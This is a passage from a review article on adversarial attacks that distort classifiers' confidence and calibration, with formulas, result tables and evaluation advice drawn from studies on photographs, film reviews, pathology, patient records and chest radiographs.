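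There is better evidence that adversarial training helps confidence rank right predictions above wrong ones under attack. On clean images, the confidence of one undefended 18-layer network separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.90. Under PGD, the AUROC fell to 0.09, which means that wrong predictions nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. An adversarially trained version of the network had AUROCs of 0.85 on clean images and 0.96 under PGD. Under Square Attack, which adversarial training does not normally use, the undefended network had an AUROC of 0.83. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that defended models have partly learned to recognize the kind of attack used in their training.

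A network's design also affects its confidence. Two designs in the study had very low confidence with or without adversarial training. One normalizes the network's internal features and the weights of its last layer, and the other is an ensemble of three networks. Changing how a network shrinks its internal images, or the function it applies between layers, also seemed to make confidence better at separating right predictions from wrong ones, though only a few models were tested.

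### Attacks that aim at the confidence

A calibration attack is a harder test of confidence than PGD or Square Attack, which targeted the label in these experiments. Obadinma and colleagues credit Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) with first identifying the danger of such attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack moved correctly classified inputs closer to the boundary between classes and wrongly classified ones further away, without changing any predicted label.

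The four calibration attacks that Obadinma and colleagues developed can all be written in terms of two quantities. Let $k$ be the class that the model predicts for the original image, and $p_k$ its probability after the perturbation:

$$M_{\text{under}} = p_k - \max_{j \ne k} p_j, \qquad M_{\text{over}} = 1 - p_k$$

- The underconfidence attack minimizes $M_{\text{under}}$, the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up. The lead is zero when the two are tied.
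- The overconfidence attack minimizes $M_{\text{over}}$, which is zero when the confidence is 100%.
- The maximum miscalibration attack minimizes $M_{\text{under}}$ for right predictions and $M_{\text{over}}$ for wrong ones.
- The random confidence attack minimizes one or the other until the confidence reaches its random target, which lies between $1/K$ and 1, where $K$ is the number of classes.

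Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. For images that a ResNet-50 had classified with about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by at least 10 points took an average of 8.5 queries to the model, and raising it to about 99% took 36.5. The shape of softmax probably explains much of this. In a two-class model, lowering confidence from 90% to 80% means narrowing the gap between the raw outputs by 0.81, while raising it to 99% means widening the gap by 2.40.

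### The highest calibration error an attack can cause

Obadinma and colleagues give a ceiling on the ECE after an attack that leaves the labels alone. It follows from the largest possible error in each prediction. The predicted class has the highest of $K$ probabilities, so its confidence cannot fall below $1/K$. For a right prediction, confidence can therefore be at most $1 - 1/K$ too low. For a wrong prediction, it can be up to 1 too high. The ECE is at most the average of these individual errors. With accuracy $q$, this gives

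$$\text{ECE} \le q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

An attack can approach this ceiling by lowering the confidence of every correct prediction almost to $1/K$ and raising the confidence of every wrong one to 100%. The correct and wrong predictions then fall into different bins, so their calibration errors don't cancel.

For a two-class model with 90% accuracy, the ceiling on calibration error is 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55. An underconfidence attack that lowers every confidence to 50% would reach 0.40, and an overconfidence attack would reach only 0.10, the model's error rate. With four classes and the same accuracy, the ceiling is 0.775.

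Making the diagnoses more accurate barely lowers the maximum expected calibration error (ECE) that an attacker can cause. Even if a two-class model is always right and its predicted labels are protected, an attacker could reduce all its confidences to just above 50%, giving it an ECE of about 0.50.

### Results on undefended models

Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes. They used calibration versions of Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Accuracy stayed at 88.1% throughout.

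| Attack | Average confidence | ECE | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 43 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 42 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 43 |

The overconfidence attack did little damage because the model was wrong on only about 12% of images, which limited how overconfident it could be. The same attack improved the calibration of a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network, lowering its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. The ViT had been underconfident, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 94%. The maximum miscalibration attack raised the ViT's ECE to 0.616. Larger networks generally took more queries to attack but were no safer.

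The maximum miscalibration attack raised the ResNet-50's ECE to 0.606, far below the ceiling of 0.99. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of steps they allowed. The attack's objective may also contribute, since it requires only a tie between the top two classes, which can occur with each at 50%. If confidence fell to 50% on every correct prediction and rose to 100% on every wrong one, the ECE would be 0.56, close to the observed value. An attack designed to give all 100 classes equal probability might raise the ECE further.

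Detectors designed for ordinary attacks often missed these attacks. On CIFAR-100, three detectors recognized ordinary Square Attack images with AUROCs of 90%, 99.8% and 100%, but their AUROCs fell to 55%, 89% and 72% for the maximum miscalibration version. They did much better on traffic signs attacked with the PGD version, with AUROCs of 87% to 99%.

Heat maps were little help either. GradCAM heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the label, hardly changed after the attacks. A doctor who checked them to see whether the model was using the right part of a radiograph would probably not notice that its confidence was false.

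Another possible defence is to average two different networks, because a perturbation designed for one may not work on the other. Obadinma and colleagues attacked the ViT with the PGD version of the underconfidence attack and gave the images to an ensemble of the ViT and the ResNet-50. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 92% to 64%, but its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048 because its accuracy fell too. The KS error was 0.014, and it can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen to between 62% and 65%, from at least 90% before the attack. The perturbations kept the ViT's labels unchanged but evidently changed many of the ensemble's.

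### How much the defences helped

Obadinma and colleagues then ran the maximum miscalibration attack against recalibration methods and defences. The table shows results on CIFAR-100. The three leaderboard models are Wide ResNets, and the others are ResNet-50s.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.88 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
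| Adversarial training | 0.79 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.84 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 0.88 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three leaderboard models | 0.62–0.69 | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but did nothing against the attack, since it doesn't make the network less sensitive to its input.

Adversarial training is meant to protect the label, but it also gave the confidence some protection, and more than training on calibration attacks did. This was also true of the ResNet-50s trained on Caltech-101, a set of everyday photographs, where the ECE after the attack was 0.079 with adversarial training and 0.264 with training on calibration attacks. On traffic signs, the figures were 0.160 and 0.324. A plausible reason is that a label attack pushes an image across a class boundary, so a network that learns to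 resist it must become less sensitive overall. A calibration attack has to stop at the boundary, so training on it may reduce the network's sensitivity less.

However, the protection was unreliable. For the ViT on CIFAR-100, adversarial training only lowered ECE from 0.616 to 0.519, and it reduced accuracy from about 94% to 89%.

The attack affected the leaderboard models least, raising their ECE by only 0.02 to 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the undefended ResNet-50. Some of this stability may arise because an attack too weak to separate right predictions from wrong ones leaves both in the same bins, where their errors partly cancel. But the models were badly calibrated before the attack, and Obadinma and colleagues conclude that this makes them unsuitable where calibration matters. That conclusion may be too harsh, since they did not recalibrate these models first.

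### Why compression scaling scores well

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues proposed, changes only the reported confidence. It assumes that the classifier is usually right, so that a low confidence is more likely to be the work of an attacker than a sign of real doubt. It divides the confidence scale into bins and maps each bin $b$ to a narrower bin $b'$ higher up the scale:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min(b') + \frac{p - \min(b)}{\text{range}(b)} \times \text{range}(b')$$

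Suppose the software maps confidences between 50% and 60% to the range from 90% to 94%. A prediction with 55% confidence then gets 92%. The software produces the new confidence by choosing a temperature for that image.

This method had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of network and image set. But ECE can be low even when the scores no longer separate safe predictions from unsafe ones. Suppose an attack on a model with 88% accuracy lowers the confidence of every right prediction and raises that of every wrong one, and compression scaling then moves the right ones to 85% and leaves the wrong ones at 100%. The ECE is 0.88 × 0.15 + 0.12 × 1.00 = 0.25, close to the 0.218 in the experiment. The wrong predictions still have the highest confidence, so a clinic that referred every case below 90% to a clinician would refer all the correct diagnoses and accept all the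 errors.

Compression scaling could also harm patients whose images nobody has attacked. If a two-class model gives "no disease" a well-calibrated probability of 55%, the patient's predicted risk is 45%. Raising the confidence to 92% lowers the predicted risk to 8%, and a doctor who treats patients with a risk above 10% would leave this one untreated. The method had little effect on the overall ECE of clean photographs, probably because few of them had low confidence, but in medicine those few could come from the patients who most need a second opinion.

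### Attacks on ImageNet models

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* offers a more direct comparison, because Emde and colleagues ran the same attacks on undefended and adversarially trained versions of one network. Their attacks search for a perturbation $\gamma$ that solves

$$\max_{\gamma}\; \eta\, L\big(f(x+\gamma),\, \omega\big) \quad \text{with the predicted class unchanged}$$

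$L$ is the usual loss of the model $f$, calculated for the class $\omega$, which is either the true or predicted class. Setting $\eta$ to 1 lowers that class's probability, and setting it to −1 raises it. The two choices of $\omega$ and two of $\eta$ give four attacks. The table shows equal-count ECE in per cent, with a budget of 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
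|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 9.03 | 3.06 | 20.69 |
| Lower the true class | 47.23 | 11.62 | 18.79 | 23.51 |
| Raise the true class | 1.06 | 7.36 | 2.49 | 21.84 |
| Lower the predicted class | 25.17 | 13.54 | 11.87 | 25.59 |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.72 | 0.91 | 5.19 | 11.92 |

The attack that lowers the probability of the true class did the most damage to the undefended models. It reduces confidence in correct predictions and may raise it in wrong ones, because some of the probability taken from the true class may go to the predicted class. It therefore works much like the maximum miscalibration attack.

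On ImageNet, the worst attack raised the undefended model's calibration error by 43.5 points and the defended model's by 4.5. Those two results come from different attacks, but the difference is just as clear for a single attack, since lowering confidence in the true class raised the defended model's error only to 11.62%. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the defended model's error by at most 5 points, compared with 16 for the undefended model. But the defended model had a higher error before any attack (20.69%) than the undefended model had after the worst one (18.79%), so a hospital choosing between these two models on calibration alone would be better off with the undefended one.

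The defended ImageNet model's low error of 0.91% is probably due to the underconfidence mentioned earlier. If its average confidence on clean images was about 9 points below its accuracy, an attack that raised confidence by about 9 points would make the two nearly equal. With a larger budget of 3/255, the same attack gave an error of 3.42%, which is consistent with the attack raising confidence above accuracy.

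By contrast, the same attack raised the undefended model's calibration error to 23.72%. Raising every confidence to 100% would produce about the same error, since a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet photographs.

The attack can still cause harm even if it improves average calibration. An attacker who raises the confidence of every prediction also raises it for the wrong ones, so fewer errors fall below a referral threshold and the hospital's clinicians receive fewer of the cases they need to check.

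### Recalibrating a defended model before the attack

Adversarial training often made confidence harder to move in these experiments, but it did not ensure that the confidence was right before an attack. Temperature scaling can partly correct a defended model's underconfidence on clean images, and for the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models it closed much of the calibration gap between defended and undefended models. It does not make confidence harder to move, so an obvious next step is to combine it with adversarial training.

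However, correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which enlarges every difference between raw outputs, including the change caused by an attack. Suppose a two-class defended model gives every clean image 65% confidence and gets 85% of them right. A temperature of 0.36 raises the confidence to 85%. Before recalibration, an attack that narrows the gap between the raw outputs by 0.2 reduces confidence from 65% to 60%. After recalibration, the same attack reduces it from 85% to 76%, nearly twice the change.

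Recalibration is still worthwhile in this example, since the recalibrated model has an ECE of 0.09 under attack, compared with 0.25 for the uncorrected model. A model with less stable output could lose more calibration. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a low ECE of 0.035 before the attack, without recalibration, but the attack raised it to 0.431.

These results also come from photographs of everyday objects and traffic signs, mostly with 100 classes or more. The numbers do not transfer directly to a two-class diagnosis, where the maximum ECE is much lower. But a small change in predicted risk can reverse a treatment decision, so a lower ECE might do as much harm.

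An experiment on medical images could test the combination directly:

1. Train undefended and adversarially trained versions of several network designs on the same images, such as chest radiographs, and repeat the training several times.
2. Fit a temperature to each model on clean validation images, and keep an uncorrected copy for comparison.
3. Attack both copies on the same test patients with label attacks and all four calibration attacks, using the same budgets.
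4. Report accuracy, ECE and Brier score separately for clean and attacked images, and count how many patients' predicted risks cross a treatment threshold.

The test set would need several thousand patients to reveal a small difference in ECE. Including both older and newer model designs would show whether the benefit of adversarial training depends on how overconfident the undefended model was.

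If the recalibrated defended models stayed within a few points of their clean ECE under attack while the undefended ones approached the ceiling, protecting the diagnosis first would be a sound policy against these attacks. If both groups approached the ceiling, patients would get somewhat less accurate diagnoses from clean images, and the confidence would be no more reliable under attack.

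## Do good calibration scores hold against an attacker who adapts?

An attack on a defended model can fail because the model is stable or because of gradient masking, in which inputs that would fool the model exist but the attacker's search cannot find them. Bad calibration alone can cause gradient masking.

### How extreme confidence hides a weakness

PGD follows the gradient of the loss $L$. For a model that divides its raw outputs $z_k$ by a temperature $T$, the gradient starts from

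$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{p_k - y_k}{T}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Take the radiograph with raw outputs of 2.0 for pneumothorax, the correct class, and 0.6 for no finding. The last column shows its confidence after an attacker has narrowed the gap between the outputs from 1.4 to 1.2.

| Temperature | Confidence | Size of gradient | Confidence after the step |
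|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | $1.6 \times 10^{-59}$ | 100% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 0.20 | 76.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.035% | 0.0005 | 50.030% |

At a temperature of 0.01, the gradient is smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores it as zero. PGD uses the gradient's sign to change the image, so a zero gradient leaves the image as it was. At a temperature of 1,000, the gradient still has a usable sign, but an attacker who can only see the reported confidence sees it move by 0.005 percentage points instead of 3.4. At any temperature, the label still changes when the gap between the raw outputs falls below zero, so the model is as easy to fool as before.

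Gradients can fall to zero without anyone changing the temperature. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. On this easy two-class task, ordinary training gave one network an average confidence of 100% on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. The gradient was zero at PGD's first step for all 1,000. A simple linear model, whose confidence was less extreme, had no zero gradients on the same bubbles. The researchers avoided the zero gradients by using a different loss.

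### Apparent robustness in text classifiers

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much more robust a miscalibrated model can appear than it is. They trained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then ran attacks that replace words or alter characters. The model's average confidence on clean reviews was 97%. They made an overconfident copy (99.98%) and an underconfident one (50.00007%) by changing only the temperature.

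They also found models that had become overconfident by accident. DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method, rescales every training gradient to the same length, which pushed the model's average confidence to 99.97%. The same rescaling made an ordinarily trained model just as overconfident.

To test whether the robustness was real, Raina and colleagues used a temperature to rescale a model's outputs, attacked the rescaled copy, and gave the resulting texts to the original model. Rescaling leaves every predicted label unchanged, so a text that fools the copy also fools the original. They chose the temperature either by recalibrating on clean validation data or by searching for the value that made an attack most successful. The table gives accuracy under two of the attacks, in per cent. Clean accuracy was 88% to 89% throughout.

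| Attack | Model | No rescaling | Recalibrated | Temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textfooler | Ordinary | 17.82 | 17.80 | – |
| Textfooler | Overconfident | 54.35 | 17.82 | 17.82 |
| Textfooler | DDi-AT | 56.54 | 18.36 | 18.88 |
| Textfooler | Underconfident | 20.98 | 21.89 | 17.82 |
| DeepWordBug | Ordinary | 20.11 | 20.05 | – |
| DeepWordBug | Overconfident | 65.60 | 21.64 | 21.06 |
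| DeepWordBug | DDi-AT | 66.73 | 22.89 | 22.28 |
| DeepWordBug | Underconfident | 32.18 | 31.52 | 21.98 |

The overconfident copy seemed three times as robust as the ordinary model, although the two give every text the same label. Under Textfooler, recalibration removed the copy's entire apparent gain of 36.5 points. DDi-AT, which does change the network, kept about half a point of its 38.7-point gain. Real robustness remains after recalibration. A model trained on DeepWordBug examples had 37.43% accuracy under that attack before recalibration and 37.45% after.

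TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by how much each one affects the output. The rankings for the ordinary model and its overconfident copy had an average rank correlation of only 0.29, so the attack often changed the wrong words.

A failed attack also makes calibration look better. Under PWWS, another attack, the overconfident copy averaged 99.95% confidence with 59.29% accuracy, a gap of about 41 points. Recalibrating the copy before the attack lowered its accuracy to 20.45%. If confidence stayed close to 100%, the true gap was nearly 80 points.

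### Why recalibration missed the underconfident model

Plain recalibration hardly affected the underconfident copy, whose average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find for an underconfident model because it must lie between 0 and 1, while the temperature for an overconfident model lies above 1 and has no upper limit.

The shape of the loss probably also matters. If the radiograph's raw outputs reach the evaluator divided by 1,000, they are only 0.0014 apart, and undoing the division takes a temperature of 0.001. But at a temperature of 1, the slope of the loss is only 0.0007. With the study's settings (a learning rate of 0.01 and 5,000 steps), plain gradient descent would lower the temperature only to about 0.96. By contrast, an overconfident model makes some errors with near-total confidence, and the enormous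 losses from those errors push the temperature up quickly.

The temperature search avoids this because it measures the attack's success directly. It takes longer and sends many similar queries, which an online service might notice and block, but an evaluator who has the model can ignore that risk. Other shortcuts worked less well. Texts that had fooled the ordinary model reduced DDi-AT's accuracy under Textfooler only to 52.47%. Platt scaling, a recalibration method with more fitted parameters, raised the underconfident copy's apparent accuracy to 70.33%, so poor recalibration can make a model seem even more robust than it is.

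Raising the temperature during training can also produce some real robustness. The network compensates by pushing its raw outputs further apart. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under Textfooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, both measured after recalibration, while clean accuracy fell by one point. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) also reports strong robustness to PGD after training at high temperatures, but finds that the gradients became small and their direction unclear. These are signs of gradient masking, so resistance to PGD alone can't show how much of that gain is real.

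Some defences deliberately randomise the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the raw outputs by a new random number at every query, to mislead attackers who can see only the scores. With a multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5, the radiograph's 80% would come out anywhere from 67% to 89%, so a doctor who submitted the same image twice could get two different scores. An attacker willing to make more queries could also repeat each one and average the gap between the raw outputs.

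### Whether calibration can help the attacker

Recalibration exposes false robustness, but in one study it also made some attacks more damaging. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, examined models that choose the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one:

$$\text{label} = \arg\min_A \sum_B C_{AB}\; p(B \mid x)$$

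Here $C_{AB}$ is the cost of answering $A$ when the truth is $B$. With two classes, this amounts to a treatment threshold set by the two costs.

The researchers used an adversarially trained network for ImageNet and treated 100 of its 1,000 classes as sensitive, as malignant tumours would be in medicine. The penalty was 200 for mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one, 5 for the reverse, and 1 or 2 for errors within either group. Two targeted attacks altered each image to push the network towards a particular wrong class, chosen at random in one attack and for its high penalty in the other. A third attack, called maxi-min, raised the expected penalty of the defender's best available answer.

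Temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1.124, lowered the network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.055 to 0.016. Attackers could also use this temperature when computing their perturbations. The table gives the average cost per image.

| Attack | Neither calibrates | Defender only | Attacker only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random target | 2.94 | 3.21 | 2.95 | 3.22 |
| Costly target | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
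| Maxi-min | 3.50 | 3.38 | 4.16 | 3.39 |

Under both targeted attacks, a calibrated defender's cost was about 0.27 higher than an uncalibrated one's. This is probably because a temperature above 1 shifts probability towards unlikely classes, including sensitive ones, so the model chooses the cautious answer more often. In a two-class version with costs of 200 and 5, the threshold for the cautious answer would be 5/205, or 2.4%. The temperature of 1.124 raises a risk of 2.0% to 3.0%, which crosses that threshold and changes the answer.

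The accuracy results fit this explanation. Under the random-target attack, calibration lowered accuracy from 41.4% to 34.2%. If each additional error had a cost of 5, the average cost would have risen by 0.36. It rose by 0.27, so the extra caution probably prevented a few of the highest-cost errors, but too few to offset the errors it added. On clean images, the kind used to fit the temperature, accuracy also fell, from 61.2% to 57.5%, but the average cost fell slightly, from 2.38 to 2.35.

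This is a weak argument against calibrating, because an attacker who knows the defence will choose whichever attack does the most harm. In the table, the worst result is 4.16 for an uncalibrated defender and 3.39 for a calibrated one. Hartnett and colleagues analysed the choices as a game and found one stable outcome, in which both sides calibrate and the attacker uses maxi-min.

That result may not generalize. The costs were arbitrary, the attacker knew them, and the attacks in the table ran for only ten steps. In longer runs against models that minimize cost, maxi-min became less effective relative to the targeted attacks, which calibration had made worse. A hospital would have to repeat the comparison with its own costs and longer attacks. Calibration also mattered less here than how the defender chose a label. Choosing the most probable label led to a cost of 13.94 under maxi-min, about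 four times the cost when the defender minimized expected cost.

### Defences that expect attacks to lower confidence

Compression scaling raises low confidences because Obadinma and colleagues assume that attacks do most of their harm by lowering them. Whether that is true depends on the model's accuracy $q$ and its number of classes $K$. Lowering every confidence to $1/K$ gives an ECE of $q - 1/K$, and raising every confidence to 100% gives $1 - q$. Raising confidence is therefore the more harmful direction when

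$$q < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With 100 classes, the limit is 50.5%, far below the 88% accuracy of their ResNet-50. With two classes, it is 75%, and a defended medical model can easily be less accurate than that. The PGD-trained model for diabetic eye disease, for example, was right on 58.8% of clean photographs. An attack that raised every confidence score to 100% would give this model an ECE of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for an attack that lowered them to 50%. A defence that raises low scores would move them in the same direction as the first attack.

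Referral depends on the related assumption that attacked inputs will have low confidence. According to *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024), a rule that rejects low-confidence inputs only withstands an attacker who knows the rule if there are no high-confidence adversarial inputs near the clean ones.

Few defences address attacks on confidence directly. In October 2024, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* identified only one study that proposed any, by Obadinma and colleagues. In that study, recalibrating a ResNet-50 with splines on Caltech-101 left an ECE of 0.104 after the attack, compared with 0.347 for temperature scaling. Neither method makes the network itself more stable. The splines may protect by compressing the range of scores, but some of the protection may come from hiding the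 signal that guided the attacker's search. Attacking the raw outputs first and applying the splines afterwards would help to separate these two effects.

### Checks for an evaluator

Tests of defences usually still start from a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes the checklist's main requirements as attacks adapted to the defence, a diverse set of attacks, and proof that each attack has converged. The paper follows common practice by running AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, uses fixed settings and checks convergence automatically.

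It is important to test a defence against a variety of attacks. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a defence that strongly resisted standard gradient attacks, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when the attack used a loss based on ratios of differences between raw outputs. Dividing all the outputs by the same temperature does not change these ratios. However, AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so it is not adapted to the defence being tested. *SoK* (2025), which gives guidelines for testing defences against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training), says that evaluators should always include an adaptive attacker and that researchers do not always do so.

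Adapting an attack can take some care. When Stutz and colleagues attacked their own low-confidence models, they kept a step only if it improved on the previous one, otherwise reduced the step size, and started some runs from the unaltered image.

AutoAttack also tries only to change the predicted label, so a study of calibration needs to add attacks that raise confidence and attacks that lower it, and to run them until more iterations no longer strengthen them. In Obadinma and colleagues' experiments, the ECE began to level off after about 500 iterations, though 100 were enough to seriously damage calibration.

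An evaluator should run all these attacks on copies of the model rescaled with a wide range of temperatures, as well as the recalibrated one, and then measure accuracy and ECE using the original model's confidences. If the average confidence on clean inputs is very close to 100%, or to $1/K$, the unscaled results may be wrong.

Testing several budgets can reveal other failures of the search. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, so a two-class model cannot be right on more than half of a balanced test set. Higher accuracy means that the attack failed. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this reasoning to defences that compress images before classifying them. Under a 400-step PGD attack with a large budget, all the models failed except one, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to gradient masking. Accuracy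 that rises with the budget also suggests a failed search, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

Finally, evaluators should repeat both the training and the attacks. The *SoK* guidelines recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over several runs. One version of DDi-AT had an average accuracy of 54% under DeepWordBug, with a standard deviation of 26 points, so a single run might have made the defence look excellent or nearly useless. After recalibration, the average fell to 28% and the standard deviation to 4 points.

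## Do the findings carry over to real health data and real threats?

Most of the evidence on confidence under attack comes from everyday photographs, traffic signs and film reviews. Researchers have attacked many health classifiers too, but they usually measure calibration on clean inputs and only accuracy on attacked ones. In an early exception, Finlayson and colleagues recorded both confidence and accuracy for their attacked pneumothorax classifier. In another, Fillioux and colleagues checked CalCErt's limits against perturbed medical images in 220 combinations of task, network and perturbation.

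### Pathology models

*THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 foundation models on images of tissue samples. Foundation models are large networks that turn an image into general-purpose features, which a hospital can use to train a small classifier for its own task. The researchers trained a linear classifier for each model on 12 sets of labelled images. On clean images, average ECE ranged from 3.2% to 7.0%.

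They then attacked the images with PGD and measured how much the F1 score fell. This score combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. At a budget of 0.0015, or about 0.4 of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the score fell by 34 points for the most robust model and by at least 69 points for the two most fragile.

Models that were better calibrated on clean images were not consistently more robust to attack. Phikon ranked 22nd for calibration and third for robustness, while Hibou-B ranked second and 14th. Across the 11 pathology models trained on images alone, the rank correlation between calibration and robustness is about −0.27, which could easily be chance with so few models. A hospital therefore can't use ECE on clean images to pick a model that resists attack.

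Marza and colleagues do not report ECE on the attacked images, although the attack already produces a prediction for each one. If accuracy fell by 34 points, average confidence would have to fall by the same amount to keep the gap between them unchanged. ECE also depends on the added classifier, and it changed when they replaced the linear one with a small neural network.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of medical images rely too heavily on the share of attacks that succeed. They ran 3,500 combinations of dataset, model, attack and perturbation budget, and also measured image quality and perturbation size, but not calibration. Success hardly depended on the budget. When they attacked convolutional networks with images made for a different network, the success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255.

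They conclude that success is largely independent of perturbation size, but a simpler explanation may be that the errors were there before the attack. They took networks trained on everyday photographs and did not train them further on the medical images. A network that has never learned the nine tissue types would get about 89% of images wrong by guessing, and their success rate counts every wrong answer after the perturbation. The result therefore provides little evidence about classifiers trained for medical use.

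### Patient records and heart recordings

In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) tested whether AI agents could audit the security of a clinical model from written instructions. The audit's reference results include both calibration and robustness for six models of patient data.

Three of the models use WDBC, a set of measurements from 569 breast biopsies, with 114 patients in the test set. The other three predict death in hospital from eight measurements in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care records, with 12,395 test records. For each dataset, Eniolade trained a logistic regression, a random forest recalibrated with Platt scaling, and a set of boosted decision trees trained on attacked examples. The table gives ECE on clean inputs and the AUROC lost under FGSM on 100 random test records. The boosted trees' ECEs are derived from their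 published calibration scores.

| Data | Model | ECE, clean | AUROC lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies | Logistic regression | 0.032 | 0.996 |
| Breast biopsies | Recalibrated forest | 0.050 | 0.479 |
| Breast biopsies | Adversarially trained trees | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.335 | 0.233 |
| Intensive care | Recalibrated forest | 0.021 | 0.676 |
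| Intensive care | Adversarially trained trees | 0.046 | 0.000 |

Of the three models of intensive care patients, the best calibrated was also the easiest to attack. The attack made it perform worse than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.32 even if it had started at a perfect 1. This agrees with the results on photographs, where recalibration gave no protection.

The attack did not reduce the trees' performance, but that may not be due to their training. Decision trees have no gradients, so the attack used those of a separate logistic regression fitted to 30% of the training data. Eniolade acknowledges that the trees may have resisted the attack, or that the attack may never have found a direction that affected their predictions.

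The ECEs also warrant some caution. The difference between 0.032 and 0.050 on the biopsies corresponds to about two patients out of 114. The ECE of 0.335 is suspiciously large for a logistic regression, because ordinary training makes the average predicted risk match the death rate in the training data. Eniolade suggests that the varied patient group caused the error. A more likely cause is that training gave extra weight to the patients who died, which is a common way to handle rare outcomes but inflates every predicted risk.

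The audit combines its results into one score out of 100, in which resistance to FGSM counts for 35% and calibration on clean inputs for 20%. The trees for breast biopsies scored 90 and received the verdict "production". A model could earn that verdict and still give false probabilities under attack, because no part of the score measures calibration on attacked inputs.

Heart recordings are open to attack as well, including by the natural-looking perturbations that Wiedeman and Wang describe. In *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a standard ECG classifier's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 56.7% as the perturbation grew to 0.3 on the paper's scale. Adversarial training at a strength of 0.01 raised clean accuracy to 82.7% and accuracy under the largest perturbation to 70.0%. At a strength of 0.1, it lowered them to 62.9% and 42.7%, both below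 the standard classifier's. A network trained with a penalty on its sensitivity did best, at 83.3% and 78.2%. Developers who copy an adversarial training strength from work on images could end up with a model that is less accurate and no safer. These accuracy figures don't show what happened to the models' confidence.

### A stress test on 150 chest radiographs

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, tested simple defences that a clinic with few resources might try. They trained a network on 600 chest radiographs to recognize COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, and tested it on 50 images of each class. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.021, about five grey levels, reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 61.3%.

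Applying a Gaussian blur to the attacked images reduced accuracy further, to 34.7%, about the same as guessing. Taking a majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each image raised accuracy to 72.7%. Gabriel and Yusuf also tried brief adversarial training. They state that all three defences failed, but give no figure for adversarial training.

A test of 150 images is large enough to show that the attack worked, since the network got 42 more images wrong. It is less informative about voting, which corrected a net 17 images. Treating the two results as if they came from separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 22 percentage points for the improvement. Comparing the same images with and without voting would be more precise, but it requires the result for each image.

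The test does not show the most damage an attack could do. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0% when the budget doubled to 0.043, so the one-step attack had missed more effective perturbations. A stronger attack such as PGD would probably have reduced accuracy further.

It is also unclear whether blurring failed to remove the attack or made the radiographs impossible to classify for a network that had not been trained on blurred ones. Running the defences on clean images would have distinguished between these explanations, but Gabriel and Yusuf ran them only on attacked images.

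They did not measure calibration, and 150 images would hardly have been enough to do so. With 15 equal bins, each bin would hold only 10 images, and a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of about 70% in every bin would have an ECE of about 0.11 by chance.

### Why health data are harder to evaluate

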